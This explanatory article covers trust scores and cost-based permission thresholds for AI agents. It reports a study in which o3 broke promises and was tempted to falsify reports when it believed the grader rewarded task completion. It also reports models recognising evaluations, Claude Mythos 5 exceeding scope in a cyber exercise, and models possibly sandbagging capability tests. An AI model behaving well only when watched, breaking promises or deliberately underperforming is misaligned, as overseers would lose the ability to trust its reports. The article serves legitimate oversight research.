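Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other version swaps these preferences. Any difference in how the two copies behave shows whose preferences the model follows.

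The researchers first tried the method on three versions of an open model, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified the right target, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which did not include safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then can't finish the job without it. These are the shares of runs in which the model kept its promise:

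| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 60% |
| Late | 91% | 13% |

A scorer using only the first column would rate the late version as more trustworthy, but the second column reverses the order. In another test, which gave it an incentive to falsify reports, the late version's behavior also depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences.

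These results don't give a probability that the invoice agent is conditional. Højmark and colleagues tested versions with no safety training, and they limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they used. On two of the four main coding tests, the preference for the grader clearly grew during training, while the evidence on the other two was mixed. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, so they may also have made honesty more prominent in general.

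Still, they show that ordinary training can produce the pattern the two-type argument depends on, so the auditors have some reason not to set their 5% to zero. Most companies that buy an agent can't use the method, because it requires retraining the model.

Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic about the training of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even though the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. These signs suggest that the model was aware of a grader, but they don't show that this awareness affected its actions.

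### What outside reviewers could conclude

The same ambiguity has come up in tests of recent models. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

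Under the beta model, 34 clean runs out of 43 give a score of 0.78, and 43 out of 43 would give 0.98. But a well-trained model and one that recognises the test would both tend to have clean runs, so the higher score does little to settle the disagreement. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies publish.

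Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances, as with the conditional agent. Anthropic argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed and that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. It acknowledges as limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

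METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as their best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than successful safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

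In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment. In the calculation with the test invoices, such awareness corresponds to the 80% chance that the agent recognises every test.

Jurkovic and colleagues also relied on a source with a stake in their verdict. They based their October review entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the published review included criticism, which is some evidence that the company didn't use this power to get a favourable verdict. Still, when a company can block reviews, a reader who sees only the published ones should allow for the possibility that others may have been blocked.

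Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. This should help because it lets reviewers check the evidence themselves, although it doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they evaluate.

METR's reason for thinking the risk is low avoids part of the two-type problem, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one even if its good behaviour is conditional. The conclusion has to be rechecked as models become more capable. It also depends on tests that reveal what a model can do, and a model with a reason to look weak could deliberately do badly on them. Anthropic therefore begins its argument with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

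## From a score to a permission

A company that believes its agent's score still has to decide what the agent may do. The sample banking policy in the first section allowed payments from a score of 0.8, and other designers have chosen thresholds such as 0.3, 0.9 or 0.98. Most of these are round numbers picked by hand, but a company can instead calculate a threshold from the value of a success and the cost of a failure.

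### A threshold from costs

Let B be what the company gains if the agent does a job properly and L what it loses if the agent fails, both compared with not letting it act. If p is the probability of success, letting the agent act gains the company pB − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero when:

p > L / (L + B)

With L = 99 and B = 1, the threshold is 0.99, because it takes 99 successes to pay for one failure.

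In the early 1980s, the sociologist James Coleman gave the same rule in terms of odds in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. In one of his examples, a London banker had half an hour to decide whether to lend a Norwegian shipowner £200,000 without a contract, so that a shipyard would release the shipowner's ship. If the banker thought the shipowner's future business was worth £2,000 (an invented figure), he needed to be 99% sure of getting the money back.

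The rule can give one agent different permissions for different jobs, even if its score is the same for all of them. The costs here are invented:

| Action | Gain from success | Loss from failure | Score needed | Allowed at 0.97? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier's file | $1 | $4 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Draft a payment for a clerk to release | $5 | $45 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Make a payment | $10 | $990 | 0.99 | No |
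| Change a supplier's bank details | $10 | $49,990 | 0.9998 | No |

The agent should also have a separate score for each job. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) attaches trust to skills instead of agents. A sales agent might be allowed to decide on its own whether a caller is a promising customer, but only to draft contract terms during the same call.

The rule works only if the score is calibrated and recent enough to meet Hood's age limits. The scoring method must also be able to produce a score that reaches the threshold. With a forgetting factor of 0.95, no agent could score above 0.955, so the invoice agent could never make payments alone.

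Some systems subtract risk from the score instead of raising the threshold. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates an agent's readiness as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, with each input between 0 and 1. An extra 0.4 of trust therefore offsets a rise in risk from 0 to 1, however much harm a failure would cause. The paper describes the weights as uncalibrated design values.

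### Severity belongs in the cost

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends estimating probabilities first and then using them to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. Many trust scores mix these two steps by falling further after a worse failure.

A company can mistakenly count the severity of violations twice. Suppose a scorer counts each violation as ten violations, and the company also requires a score of 0.99 because a violation does 99 times as much harm as a success does good. The agent's true odds of success are ten times the odds its score implies, so it needs a success rate of about 0.999 to qualify. The company is then treating a violation as 990 times as harmful as a success is good, probably without knowing it.

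A score that includes severity is also hard to use for different decisions. A penalty based on the cost of a bad payment is much too harsh for deciding whether the agent may read files. And if the company insures against bad payments, it should lower its threshold, but it has no reason to change its estimate of how often the agent makes them.

Severity belongs in the update when it is evidence about the agent. If hijacked agents make large unapproved payments more often than careless ones, a large unapproved payment should raise the probability of a hijacking more than a small one.

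The best argument for a deliberately pessimistic score is that it requires no estimate of the damage a hijacked agent could do, which companies often can't predict. It is also easy to program and errs on the side of stopping the agent. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings of their score, which falls quickly and rises slowly, and the legitimate request in each trial still went through. But each trial included only one such request, so the test can't show how often the score would interrupt ordinary work.

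But a penalty of ten is itself a guess about costs, and it is harder to notice inside a score.

If the company estimates a 90% chance that a failure will cost $1,000 and a 10% chance that it will cost $100,000, the expected loss is $10,900. For a job worth $10, that gives a threshold of about 0.9991. The company can be as cautious as it likes about the costs without changing the score, which remains an estimate that audits can test.

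### When a check is worth its price

The company can also have someone check a payment before it goes out. *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Costantini and Pitoni) includes a similar middle option in a logic for software agents. Each action has its own trust thresholds, and an agent that is able to do a job but not trusted enough to do it alone can delegate it.

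Suppose a clerk can check for the required approval at a cost of $2 and never makes a mistake. For a payment with a score of 0.97 and the costs in the table, the average results are:

- paying without a check: 0.97 × $10 − 0.03 × $990 = −$20.00
- refusing to pay: $0
- checking first: 0.97 × $10 − $2 = $7.70

Checking is the best choice for any score between 0.20 and 0.998. Above 0.998, the expected loss from a violation is less than the $2 cost of a check, and below 0.20, the payment is too unlikely to be proper to justify a check. The option to check therefore raises the threshold for paying without one to 0.998, from 0.99 when the only alternative was to refuse. A check that cost more than $9.90 would never be the best choice.

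Doctors face the same three choices. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test only when the probability falls between them.

Real checkers make mistakes. In an example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a person gives a robot the right diagnosis 80% of the time, an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the penalty for asking is 3 units, the robot should ask when its own diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. With a penalty of 1, that threshold rises to 82%, and with a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

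The cost of a check includes the cost of waiting for it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that share a person's limited attention. If the clerk is free in one hour out of four on average, and each hour of delay costs $1, waiting raises the cost of a $2 check to about $6. The agent should then pay without asking once the score reaches 0.994, instead of 0.998.

A check has value only if its result could change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that stored a shipping address sixty days ago. The agent should use the address unchecked for routine documents but confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

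An unreliable check can also become useless when the stakes are very high. Suppose the clerk is right only 90% of the time, whether or not the approval exists. For a payment with a score of 0.97, a "yes" from the clerk raises the probability of approval to 0.9966 and a "no" lowers it to 0.78. The company should then pay even after a "no" if a violation costs less than about $36, and refuse even after a "yes" if it costs more than about $2,910. When a violation costs $990, the check is worth up to $5.76, compared with $9.70 for a perfect check.

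Wang and colleagues built a program that chooses checks in this way and tested it on 640 simulated tasks. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and the measured rate of harmful approvals was 0% for both.

Checks can also change how an agent behaves. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James, 2001) presents an economic model in which an employer either trusts a worker or pays to monitor him, and workers are more likely to do the job properly when monitored. A clean record of checked payments may therefore overstate how well an agent would behave without checks.

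### When the spread matters

The spread of the posterior doesn't affect a decision about a single payment, but it does matter when one permission covers many.

Two agents can both score 0.98 but carry different risks. The auditors know that one agent, the steady one, violates the rule on 2% of payments. They are unsure about the other, which has a 90% chance of never violating the rule and a 10% chance of violating it on a fifth of its payments. Over a hundred payments, the company should expect two violations from either agent. But the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 30,000 for the steady agent and 10% for the uncertain one. A company that could survive five violations but not ten should prefer the steady agent.

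If the company can check payments and change its decision later, the uncertain agent is more attractive. After twenty clean payments, its score rises to 0.9997, which is high enough for it to make payments without checks. The steady agent's score stays at 0.98 however many clean payments it makes, so the company has to keep paying for checks. The checks on the uncertain agent prevent violations and reveal which kind of agent it is.

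Learning from violations helps less when the harm is irreversible, so the company may also want to limit the chance of a disaster directly. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $10, but only the second could bankrupt a small company. Wang and colleagues' program therefore checks both the expected loss and the probability that the loss exceeds a set limit before it lets an agent act.

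### Promotion after 48 clean runs

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a beta score to decide which information an agent may see and act on. The score starts from the uniform prior and covers the agent's last 100 operations. If it exceeds a threshold (the suggested value is 0.98), a separate language model acting as verifier can promote the agent by one level. A single violation demotes the agent immediately, and it loses access to the kind of information it mishandled.

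If every operation counts equally, 48 successes with no failures give a score of 49/50, or exactly 0.98, and a 49th success takes the agent past the threshold. At a score of 0.98, promotion makes sense if a failure does at most 49 times as much harm as a success does good. Li and colleagues use one threshold for the whole system, though failures at higher levels presumably do more harm.

The 48 clean runs are fairly weak evidence about the agent's violation rate. The rate still has a 37% probability of being above 2%, and a 5% probability of being above 5.9%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 2%, the company would need 148 clean runs, more than the 100 that the score normally covers. Li and colleagues recommend a longer record, perhaps 150 or 200 operations, for a promotion of two or more levels.

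Immediate demotion limits the damage if someone notices the violation and can reverse it. But the promotion rule can undo the demotion. An agent with 99 clean operations followed by one violation scores 100/102, or 0.9804, so it immediately qualifies for promotion again. The company could prevent this by requiring a new run of clean operations after each demotion.

Li and colleagues also give more weight to operations that involve more sensitive information. If each operation counted as five, ten clean ones would be enough for promotion.

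In the SAFEFLOW paper's tests on 332 scenarios with misleading screens, ten models took unsafe actions 56% to 79% of the time without the system and never with it. These results are for the whole system, including the verifier and strict limits on what information an agent may act on. Each scenario is a separate task, so the tests can't show whether the 0.98 rule promotes the right agents.

### Promotion by the calendar

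Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) borrows its four levels from office careers:

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum record for promotion to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions that a person must approve | 4 weeks, with more than 95% of recommendations accepted |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 8 weeks, with more than 99% accuracy |
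| Principal | Act alone within an approved domain | – |

Promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value, approval from named people and a record free of critical incidents. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. Some of these requirements cover risks that a trust score can miss. For example, the tests before promotion to Principal include deliberate attacks, which the agent may never have faced in its ordinary work.

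The framework sets minimum durations but no minimum number of actions. An invoice agent that makes twenty payments a month in the $25,000 to $50,000 range would make about 37 in eight weeks. If all 37 were proper, its accuracy would be 100%, but under the uniform prior there would still be a 68% probability that its violation rate was above 1%.

The rule on critical incidents also favours agents that do little. An agent that causes an average of one critical incident per 10,000 actions has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 actions without one, but a 99.6% chance of getting through 37.

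The acceptance rate can also mislead because a tired clerk who approves everything would give every agent 100%. The Alliance lists approval fatigue as a risk at the Junior level. *The Agentic Company OS* has a level at which the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample of its work. If the sample is random, the company keeps getting evidence about how the agent behaves unsupervised.

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also promotes each skill separately. Promotion requires evidence and a person's authorization, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. This asymmetry is easier to defend than one built into the score, because it makes permission harder to gain than to lose without changing the estimate of the agent's performance.

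### Do agents check each other sensibly?

Agents that work in teams also have to decide when to check each other. Chen (2026) studied this in *Trust Between AI Agents* with a game in which four players must assemble a four-part password to escape. Each player knows one part and starts with four coins. Each round, a player can pass, spend a coin to check another part, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, a random player dies.

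Three players used the model under test, while a script controlled the fourth. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games with versions that didn't. The table shows the average number of checks per game, on all teammates together:

| Model | No memory | Memory, reliable teammate | Memory, teammate failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
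| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable teammate, the first four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because the paper's main table marks its drop as statistically significant, but the statistical appendix contradicts this.

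Some of the reduction in checks may reflect better teamwork in general rather than trust. One Opus agent noted that everyone was now escaping in a single round, which leaves fewer rounds for checking. Chen's comparison with an unreliable teammate helps to separate the two explanations. Of the four models that cut their checks most, three cut them less after the teammate failed early on. Sonnet made the same number of checks either way.

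The models also differed in whom they checked after that failure. GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, which is an equal share for each part of the password. When the teammate instead failed twice after three reliable games, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, both more than with a reliable teammate.

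Two failures in a row caused more suspicion than two failures spread apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate that had failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% at one that had failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. A beta score would treat both records alike, and a beta score with forgetting would give more weight to the failure in game 5. A hidden Markov model could produce this pattern, because consecutive failures are stronger evidence that an agent has entered a bad state.

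The samples were small, at five runs per model with a reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures. GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest. In the games with failures, 99% of Flash's deaths came from rounds when nobody volunteered. But the game rewards players for the coins they have left, so each check lowers the score, and the game also penalizes delay. If delay carried no penalty and a wrong answer killed the whole team, more checking might have been the better strategy.
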